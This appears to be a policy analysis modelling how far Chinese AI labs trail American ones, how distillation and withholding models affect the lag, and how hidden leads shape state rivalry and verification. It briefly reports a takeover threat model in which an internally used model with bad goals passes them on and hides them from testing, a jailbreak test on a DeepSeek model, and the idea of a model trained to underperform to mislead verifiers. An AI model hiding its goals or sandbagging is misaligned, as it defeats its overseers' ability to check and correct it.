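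Users in the second model discover nothing themselves (h = 0), yet they always end up advancing as fast as the frontier. The equation for AI developers has the same property. If there were no releases and s_o were 1, a follower that did no research of its own would settle 12 months behind the leader, however fast the leader went. That is hard to believe if the leader automates its research. It follows from the assumption that spillovers keep growing in proportion to the follower's distance from the leader.

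### Followers that fall behind for good

Benhabib and Spiegel (2002), in *Human Capital and Technology Diffusion*, changed that assumption. They applied the Nelson–Phelps idea to countries, with the United States as the leader, and let each country make some discoveries of its own. They compared two forms of spillover. In the exponential form, which Nelson and Phelps used, a country gains more from the leader the further behind it is, without limit. In the logistic form, the gain levels off, because a country that is very far behind can't make much use of the newest technology.

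The equation for AI developers falls between the two if a fixed number of index points represents a fixed ratio of productivity. The table shows how much each form adds to a follower's yearly growth when the spillover coefficient, c, is two percent.

| Follower's productivity, as a share of the leader's | Exponential | In between | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| One half | 2.0% | 1.4% | 1.0% |
| One tenth | 18% | 4.6% | 1.8% |
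| One hundredth | 198% | 9.2% | 1.98% |

In the logistic column, the gain never exceeds c. If the leader's own discoveries outpace the follower's by more than c, spillovers can't make up the difference at any distance, and the follower falls further behind every year. This can't happen in the other two columns.

Benhabib and Spiegel tested the forms on data from 84 countries between 1960 and 1995. They estimated a parameter that equals −1 for the exponential form, 0 for the intermediate form and 1 for the logistic. Their main estimate was 2.3, which is clear evidence against the exponential form but only weak evidence against the intermediate one, because it differed from 0 only at the ten percent significance level. When they used average schooling over the period instead of schooling in 1960, the estimate was close to 1 but too imprecise to exclude 0.

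Their estimates also implied that a country whose adults averaged less than 1.78 years of schooling in 1960 would fall further behind the United States. Of the 27 countries below this threshold, 22 did fall further behind over the next 35 years. By 1995 the threshold had risen slightly, but only Mali, Mozambique, Nepal and Niger were still below it. So "for good" means until the follower can absorb more, which most of these countries achieved by educating more people.

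*Avoiding the Trap*, a Kiel Institute working paper on the same problem, objects to a related feature of the logistic form, that technology spreads fastest across a medium-sized gap. It calls this "an artificial construction" that economists adopted to explain their data. The objection is fair, and it applies more strongly to AI because there is no comparable dataset covering 84 followers over 35 years.

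Still, there are reasons to expect something similar. Chinese labs have enough people who can understand published research, but they are short of chips. Benhabib and Spiegel note that frontier technology may not suit a follower whose resources differ greatly from the leader's. Epoch AI makes a similar point about algorithms. Some innovations, such as the transformer, save proportionally more compute in larger training runs, so a lab with few chips benefits less from them. Such a lab could be unable to train a ten-trillion-parameter model even if it knew exactly how one works.

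To see how much this matters, replace s_o × D in the equation with a spillover that levels off:

15 × (1 − e^(−D / 15))

A follower close to the leader still gains about one point a year from spillovers for each point of distance, but the gain can never exceed 15 points a year. With no releases and the original rates, the distance settles at 16.5 points instead of ten, and the lag at 11 months instead of 6.7. If both developers then double their pace, the follower needs 20 points a year from spillovers to keep the distance from growing, but can get at most 15. The distance therefore grows by at least five points a year, and the lag eventually grows by almost two months a year. In the original equation, the same doubling left the lag unchanged.

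### When fast following would end

Stopping releases removes s_r. The lag then keeps growing only if the leader's research stays ahead of the follower's and one of two other conditions is met.

The other channels might close as well. With the original numbers, if s_o were zero, the distance would grow by ten points a year and the backward-looking lag by 6.7 months a year. The forward-looking lag would grow even faster. A follower ten points behind and improving by eight points a year would need 15 months to reach the leader's present level through independent invention.

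To close every other channel, leaders would have to stop publishing useful methods, prevent theft, and keep departing employees from passing on what they know. Followers would also have to stop learning from one another anything that began with the leader. But a very small s_o would have much the same effect for years. At 0.1, the lag would in theory level off at five and a half years, but the distance would take almost seven years to get halfway to its own final level. For the first two or three years, nobody could tell this apart from a lag that grows for ever.

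Fast following could also end if the other channels stayed open but followers could no longer use what came through them, as in the example with a limit of 15 points. This seems more likely, because it only requires the leader's research to speed up by more than the follower's chips and staff can absorb, not perfect secrecy. Withholding models would contribute by closing the channel that is easiest for followers to use, since training on good answers takes less work than rebuilding a method from hints.

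### What the equation leaves out

In practice, spillovers arrive irregularly. DeepSeek publishes a paper, or a researcher changes jobs, and then nothing may happen for months. Theft is the extreme case. Suppose every other channel is closed, and a follower steals the leader's best model once every two years on average, catching up completely each time. Between thefts, it falls ten points further behind each year. Its long-run average distance from the leader is 20 points, the same as the equation gives for a steady s_o of 0.5, but at any particular time it might be level with the leader or 50 points behind.

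In *Innovation and imitation*, Benhabib, Brunet and Hager (2020) found something like this in models with a limited number of firms. When innovation and imitation happen at random, the gap between the best and worst firms fluctuates and occasionally becomes large. One unusually long lag would therefore be weak evidence that following had ended. Since 2023 the Chinese lag has ranged from four to 14 months, and it shrank again after reaching 14.

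The equation also measures capability on a single scale, and the distance can depend heavily on which scale is used. *美国大模型为何再度领先？* (祁, 2026), an article by a Chinese AI entrepreneur on why American models have pulled ahead again, describes how Artificial Analysis revised its index at the end of October, adding real software engineering, scientific research tasks and more unpublished tests. Kimi K3.1 Pro ranked fourth on the old version and is now 12th, with 47 points against 65 for Claude Fable 5.2. The revision probably explains the fall in its score between October and December. 祁 thinks the new tests may have exposed a gap that older benchmarks missed. If so, s_r and s_o are probably higher for skills that followers can see and practise than for long, open-ended work, and fast following could end in one kind of task while continuing in another.

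A limit on compute appears in the equation only through h. A shortage of chips also restricts what a follower can absorb, so the equation understates the harm, perhaps badly. By Greenblatt's formula, which Kwa uses, a lab with equally good researchers but a fifth of the compute would make 8.7 points of progress a year to the leader's 18, close to the invented figure of 8. With a twenty-fifth of the compute, it would make about four points a year, and without releases its lag would be 9.2 months instead of 6.7. This is a surprisingly small penalty. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, similarly expected China to be only three to six months behind despite an American advantage of about five to one in compute.

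Withholding could matter less than the equation implies if followers can learn from old or weaker models. The continued use of GPT-4o as a teacher suggests they can. Followers would then lose less when a leader held back only its newest model, and they would keep learning from old public models even after surpassing those models.

The equation also doesn't allow a follower to overtake the leader unless h exceeds g. Spillovers shrink to zero as the gap closes, so a follower that only copies can at best draw level. Neowin's *Google AI chief warns China is only months behind Western models* quotes Demis Hassabis asking much the same thing about China: "can they innovate something new beyond the frontier?" Epoch AI suggests this might happen because labs with little compute have more reason to try unproven methods that would save a lot of it, while a failed attempt wastes more in a larger training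 run. It still expects labs with more compute to make more of the discoveries, as they have so far. A lucky follower could overtake the leader for a while, and if it then withheld its own model, the former leader would be the one trying to catch up.

### Measuring the two channels

Even a perfect measurement of today's lag can't show what would happen without releases. A settled lag of 3.3 months under full release, with the same g and h, fixes only the sum of s_r and s_o. All of these combinations fit it:

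| s_r | s_o | Lag with full release | Lag with no release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 3.3 months | 4.4 months |
| 1 | 1 | 3.3 months | 6.7 months |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 3.3 months | 13.3 months |
| 1.9 | 0.1 | 3.3 months | 5.6 years |
| 2 | 0 | 3.3 months | Grows without limit |

Much of the disagreement about distillation is over which row is closest to the truth. Beren's view that followers could replace what they get from American models belongs near the top, and the American agencies' view belongs near the bottom.

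Measuring how quickly followers make up the extra distance after a leader jumps ahead would be most informative. With s_r and s_o both at 1, they would make up half of it in about four months if the leader releases the new model and in about eight if it doesn't. Comparing released and unreleased advances would therefore make it possible to estimate s_r and s_o separately. The comparison would need many advances, because even a complete halt to releases would widen the distance by only about half a point in three months and three points in a year, both less than the uncertainty in Kimi K3's score.

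An analyst would also need to know when leaders finished their models and how the withheld ones scored, since R is otherwise a guess. To estimate the distillation part of s_r, a lab could train the same base model twice, once with a frontier model's answers and once without, and convert the difference into months of its usual progress.

*Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) looks for spillovers statistically. In each skill category, it compares a developer's new model with the developer's previous model and with the best rival model. For each additional point the best rival scored, the new model scored 0.08 points lower, with a standard error of 0.12, so there was no detectable effect. If a follower released a model every six months and s_r and s_o were both 1, the new model should have scored about 0.6 points higher.

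This is some evidence that spillovers are weaker than in the worked cases, but the method could easily miss them. It removes anything that raises all developers' scores in the same quarter, as a widely copied advance would. The comparison presumably also includes the leaders, who have less to copy.

The same paper finds that developers improve most in the skills where they are behind, and suggests diminishing returns as a possible reason. A follower may have easier problems left to solve. This catch-up would look like a spillover in measured lags and count towards s_o, even though no information would have passed from the leader and secrecy could not stop it.

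Separating the parts of s_o requires different records. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), a paper on when developers should release open-weight models, proposes estimating separate probabilities over time for leaks, theft, independent development and foreign releases. It calls for records that begin when a developer decides whether to release a model, including who received it and what substitutes were available. Records made at the time would be much better than the present evidence, which is largely accusations companies made after catching someone.

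tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, would rather know what the gap would be if American companies slowed down. They divide Chinese capability into a home-grown part and a part derived from the United States. The second part includes distillation, but also smuggled chips, which in the equation belong to h, because a smuggled chip is just as useful to a lab that has nearly caught up. The distinction matters for their question. If the leader halved its pace to nine points a year and h stayed at 8, the lag would settle at less than a month with full release and 1.3 months with none. Against a leader that slow, withholding models would protect very little, and nearly everything would depend on how fast the follower could go by itself.

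## What an invisible lead does to competition between states

A government responding to a foreign AI programme has to judge how far ahead the programme is and how certain that estimate is. Fast following makes both easier, since it keeps leads short and leaves plenty of public models to test. If leaders stop releasing their best models, their lead may grow, and rivals may also no longer know how big it is. A government might react quite differently to a larger lead than to uncertainty about its size.

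### A longer lead and a hidden one

In Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's game, a state gains nothing by racing alone as long as a decisive lead is hard to get. If withholding models makes such a lead easier, the payoff for racing alone rises from 3 back towards 4, and racing becomes the better choice even against a rival that holds back.

Hiding a lead affects what each state believes about the other. Suppose a decisive advantage is so unlikely that racing alone is worth only 2.5, while the other payoffs stay at 3 if neither races, 1 if both do and 0 for holding back alone. A state then does better by holding back only if it is more than two thirds sure its rival will too. If it is 80 percent sure, it can expect 2.4 from holding back and 2.2 from racing, but if it is 50 percent sure, it can expect 1.5 from holding back and 1.75 from racing. States that can't see each other's best models may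 struggle to be confident enough to hold back, so they could end up racing when both would have preferred not to, even if neither has gained ground.

Public evidence can lead a government to underestimate or overestimate a rival's AI. In the earlier example of a year without releases, the follower ended up nine points ahead of the leader's last public model but five points behind its best one. A trusting government would conclude that its own companies had won, while a suspicious one might imagine a lead much larger than five points. The AI safety FAQ *If the US slows down AI research won’t China just get there first?* says that American officials made policy during the Cold War around a "bomber gap" and a "missile gap" that didn't exist. Satellite photographs helped settle the missile question in the early 1960s, but photographs of a data centre don't show what the models inside it can do.

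Governments and commentators already disagree about who is gaining, even though most models are on sale. *In A.I. Race, U.S. Models Have the Edge* (Volz and Metz, 2026) reports that Western experts generally put the United States around six months ahead. Asia Times reports that Chinese state media and commentators said Washington had asked for AI talks in September because it feared that Beijing was getting the upper hand. Some of that is surely propaganda, but withholding the best models would leave less evidence and make such disagreements harder to resolve.

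### The case for a lead of 12 to 24 months

Anthropic thinks the United States and its allies could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. An American advance that year would then not reach China until 2029 or 2030, which would give democracies "critical breathing room" to set the rules and norms for frontier AI. Anthropic also expects a large lead to deter aggression and give Washington leverage in negotiations with Beijing on AI and trade.

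Anthropic's safety argument is mostly about what happens without such a lead. A close race pushes companies to test less and makes governments reluctant to regulate for fear of falling behind. Anthropic adds that Chinese labs take fewer precautions. Only three of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. In an American government test, a DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests made with a common jailbreak, compared with eight percent for American models.

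In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, says he believes that even an extra year or two of safety work on today's models could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. He argues that slowing down would have achieved little in 2023, because researchers could not have learned much about the dangers of later models from the weak ones of the time, but that today's models are much more informative.

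But a lead over China doesn't relieve the pressure that American companies put on each other. OpenAI put GPT-5.5 on sale soon after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and it would have had the same reasons to hurry even if every Chinese lab had been two years behind. A longer lead would mainly weaken one argument against regulation, which is that any delay lets China win the race. That could help a lot if governments then regulated.

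Withholding models also seems unlikely to produce a lead this long. In the worked cases, ending releases left the follower less than a year behind unless there was a limit on how much it could absorb from the leader. Anthropic's proposal relies on stricter chip controls and action against distillation rather than on withholding, and in its favourable scenario American AI is on sale around the world. Rivals would have a fairly good idea of the size of such a lead.

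Anthropic's arguments therefore only partly apply to a hidden lead. The leader would still have breathing room, but an advantage can't deter a government that doesn't know about it, and a negotiator can't use it as leverage without revealing something about it. The leader would probably have to give up some secrecy to get the political benefits Anthropic describes.

### How a rival might respond

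In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks how China would react if the United States gained the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wants. In Anthropic's scenario, China has more reason to cooperate. A government that expects to be shut out for good might instead spend more on its own programme, steal models, sabotage the leader's work, or use force over some other dispute while it still can.

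The best-known argument that such threats could keep the peace is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran Scale AI. They describe a standoff similar to mutual assured destruction, in which neither nuclear power attacks because the other would retaliate. In their version, which they call mutual assured AI malfunction, a state that tries to dominate through AI can expect its rivals to disable the project. The rivals could start with spying and covert interference in training runs, then escalate to open cyberattacks and finally to physical attacks on data centres. If each side knows this, neither gains much by trying.

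Rival states most want to deter each other from developing AI that improves itself with little human involvement. A company would probably achieve this first with an internal model, so it might never show up in a public release. Deterrence therefore depends on spying. A state has to find out that its rival is getting close in time to act, and also has to recognize when its rival isn't close.

In *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours halting the development of superintelligence, replies that self-improving AI is a poor line to draw. Rivals would have trouble telling when a project had crossed it, and might have too little time to act if they waited for clear evidence. Abecassis would draw earlier and clearer lines. His objection is especially strong for withheld models, since even METR needed weeks inside Anthropic to estimate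 how much AI had sped up the company's research.

Uncertainty alone could lead to an attack, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a rival expects retaliation for sabotage to do it 5 units of harm. Sabotage works half the time, and when it works it prevents a loss of 100 units if the leader was about to gain a decisive advantage. The rival then gains from sabotage, on average, if the chance that the leader is about to gain that advantage is above ten percent. Suppose this chance is two percent when the lead is six months and 40 percent when it is three years. A rival that can see the lead is six months does nothing, but one that can't see it, and believes there is a one-in-three chance that it is three years rather than six months, puts the danger at about 15 percent and attacks.

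Secrecy can also prevent an attack. If the rival thinks there is only a one-in-ten chance of a three-year lead, it puts the danger at about six percent and waits, even if the lead really is three years. Hiding therefore helps a leader whose lead is large and unsuspected, and hurts one whose lead is small but widely feared to be large. A leader with a small lead has good reason to prove that it is small. But if leaders with small leads usually do that, governments will start to treat silence as a sign of a large lead.

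The cost of attacking an American data centre would be far higher than 5, because the United States has nuclear weapons and would know roughly who had done it. Sabotage might also gain the rival only a few months. The rival seems much more likely to spend more and steal more, since both carry less risk and help its own programme. Covert interference is harder to judge, because a sabotaged training run may look like one that failed by accident.

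Better security makes a company's model weights harder to steal, but it also makes it harder for the company to let rivals see how far ahead it is. It blocks the spying through which a nervous government might have learned that the lead was only six months.

### The case for a small internal–public gap

*Beware delaying public deployment*, a post on the AI Futures Project's notes blog, argues for hiding models less. Its main concern is an AI takeover, either by a system with its own goals or on behalf of a small group of people. In the post's argument, a company uses a model internally to build a stronger one. If the first model has bad goals and does most of the research, it can pass those goals on to its successor. Testing the successor before public release may be too late, because it might be able to hide its goals and the company would be under heavy pressure to release it.

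Delaying public release doesn't slow the internal work, but it keeps other people from seeing what is happening. In *AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in 2025, only the leading company and a few senior officials see AI research accelerate, while public models are months behind. The rest of society has too little information to respond. Earlier release would let outsiders study the model, help defenders prepare for attacks that use it, and leave less power with one company. According to the post, releasing a model only to selected partners, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, misses most of these benefits.

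The post doesn't discuss rival states' fears at length, but a small gap ought to calm those too. A government can test a public model itself instead of relying on the developer's claims. The British and American institutes could measure Kimi K3's hacking ability because Moonshot had released it, and Chinese testers can measure that of American models on sale, though they may need a reseller's account.

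The post admits that public release also speeds up rivals' research, because they can use the model in that research or distil it. This brings dangerous AI closer and shrinks the lead. The post calls this "plausibly the biggest downside" but guesses that the benefits outweigh it. It also accepts that delaying release probably reduces misuse in the short term, and might be the best policy for someone worried only about misuse over the next few weeks or months. It suggests limiting the help to rivals by blocking requests about frontier AI research, as Anthropic does with Fable 5.

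For models that can nearly automate AI research, the post goes further and recommends that a company release them publicly before using them for its own research. The company could do this during the 60-to-90-day waiting period that Amodei has proposed. Its competitors would then have the model before it had helped build a successor. But a Chinese lab wouldn't have to wait, and could start using the model for research two or three months before the company that made it. A company is unlikely to agree to that unless its competitors face the same rule or the filter works much better than it probably does now.

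### Whether the United States could slow down alone

A bigger lead might be most useful for the time it gives the leader to slow down. tilmanr and Schaeffer consider a case in which no deal with China is possible but American companies agree among themselves to slow down. How safe this is depends on how much of China's progress is home-grown. Progress derived from American work would eventually slow too, because there would be less new work to draw on, but home-grown progress would continue.

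The lag equation can show how much this matters. Suppose the leader stops completely when the follower is ten points behind, and each of the two groups of channels has a strength of 1 while open. The table gives how long the follower takes to catch up.

| Follower's own research | Leader's best model stays on sale | No access to the leader's models | No spillover of any kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 points a year | 7.5 months | 9.7 months | 15 months |
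| 4 points a year | 10.8 months | 15 months | 30 months |

Cutting off access to the leader's models gives the leader two to four extra months, compared with three to 15 from halving the pace of the follower's own research. Access matters during a pause because the leader's best model isn't improving, and followers can keep distilling it until they have learned what they can. tilmanr and Schaeffer single out distillation because they think it plausibly contributes a lot and is relatively easy to fix.

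A long American pause would probably end with a Chinese lab in front, because the efficiency gains that Moonshot reported for K3 came largely from its own work on architecture and training. A follower with no research of its own would get ever closer to the paused leader but never pass it, so against such a follower the United States could stop for years and risk no more than a near tie. The FAQ makes a similar point, that an American slowdown might slow China too because Chinese work seems to rely heavily on research published abroad.

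This is why Lifland (2026), of the AI Futures Project, doesn't think in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that the United States can make AI safe by slowing down alone. Lifland thinks that getting the risk very low would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead. The longest pause in the table is two and a half years. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible to show China that the United States was serious, then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. If China seemed determined to build superintelligence regardless, Lifland would have American companies resume as slowly as they could without losing.

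Amodei rejects a pause, mainly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He prefers smaller delays, which use up much less of a lead. The AI Futures Project estimates that his waiting period, applied to every improved model from January 2027, would push back the full automation of AI research by about two months. That would use up a third of a six-month lead if Chinese labs didn't slow down. Anthropic's 14-day version would cause a delay of about two weeks if the company kept to it throughout. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that safety measures affect the race too little to matter, so little that it isn't clear which side they favour. That is plausible for testing rules and short waits, but not for a pause of several years.

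A hidden lead would make all this harder to plan, even for the American government, because officials would need to know how far ahead the best internal models were before deciding how much of the lead to give up. Secrecy would also obscure the signal that Lifland wants to send, because to a Chinese official, an American company that had paused its research would look much like one that had stopped releasing models so that it could race in secret.

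### Showing capability without releasing the model

A company can reveal a lot about a model without letting anyone use it. When Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview, it still reported a score that scaling01 could use to estimate the model's ECI. OpenAI's mathematics manuscripts showed what an unreleased model could do, and mathematicians could check the proofs. Both leads were visible, although outsiders couldn't query either model at the time.

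However, results like these only show that a developer has a model at least this good. A rival government worried about a hidden lead needs to know that the developer doesn't have a much better model. A company could submit an older model for testing, or train a model to do badly on purpose. A jointly designed test with unpublished questions would make a high score hard to fake, but it wouldn't prevent either tactic.

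Current American rules reveal little about models that stay internal. Under the executive order of 2 June, the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", according to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*. Review is voluntary and comes before public release, so it reveals nothing about a model that a company never plans to release. In September, President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord covers more of what happens inside the companies, but *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* (Kanchwala) points out that it isn't legally binding.

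Amodei's proposed legislation would go further. Companies would have to assess the risks of training and using models internally, and to disclose serious incidents publicly. The government could block internal use as well as public release. Lifland supports all of this, though he expects fights over which models are too dangerous. The legislation would give American officials a much better view of the lead. The Chinese government would see only what the companies or the American government published, and might reasonably wonder what had been left out.

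Embedded evaluators come closer to providing independent evidence. Amodei compares them with the supervisors that regulators place inside banks, and regards them as the key to verifying any promise to slow down. From the public findings of METR's work at Anthropic, for example, a rival government can learn roughly how much the company's progress has sped up, and that AI can't yet make major contributions by itself to the most important parts of training. If the government believes these findings, they offer useful reassurance about how close Anthropic is to fully automated research.

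Chinese officials have some reason to doubt METR's findings. METR is American, it works at Anthropic with the company's permission, and Anthropic redacted much of METR's best evidence. Chinese evaluators inside Anthropic would be more convincing to Beijing, but they would see the secrets the redactions protect. Evaluators from a neutral country might be a compromise, though both governments would have to trust them not to pass on what they learned. The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* calls for a body with legitimacy beyond any one coalition to certify the most dangerous systems, and recommends drawing on decades of experience with arms control.

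Limits on compute would be easier to check than statements about capability. Chips and power stations are hard to hide, and inspectors could in principle measure how much computing a company used without seeing its code. Lifland favours a cap on the compute that companies use for AI research. Inspectors would still have to distinguish research from serving customers, which can run on the same chips. Better algorithms also get more out of the same chips, so any cap would have to keep falling to hold capability at a fixed level. Even so, a cap would give inspectors some idea of the most a company could be doing in secret, which they can't get from test scores.

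The two governments made a small start after their September summit by agreeing to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and scheduling a dialogue on AI for November (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*). The channel could help if, for example, an American company's AI agents accidentally broke into Chinese computers and Beijing mistook it for an attack. It doesn't oblige either side to disclose how capable its models are.

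The think tank Institute for Progress recommends using the dialogue to prepare verification measures and agree on guidelines for managing rapid growth in AI capabilities. It cites a July letter in which more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the American government to build the capacity to control the pace of automated AI research through international coordination. The same set of proposals, summarised in Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, also includes extending the American lead over China. A longer lead might give negotiators more time, but it could also make China less willing to accept a deal that froze both countries' AI capabilities at their existing levels.

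Some Chinese experts have already told the state newspaper Global Times that the American camps for and against slowing down AI both want to contain China, according to Sputnik's *US Tug-Of-War to Slow AI Designed to Contain China* (2026), a report in Russian state media. State media have their own reasons to print this, but the suspicion has some basis, because Amodei wants to coordinate with China on safety while keeping the export controls that hold it back. Under those terms, Beijing would probably believe an American announcement of a new capability more readily than an American promise that nothing stronger was being withheld.
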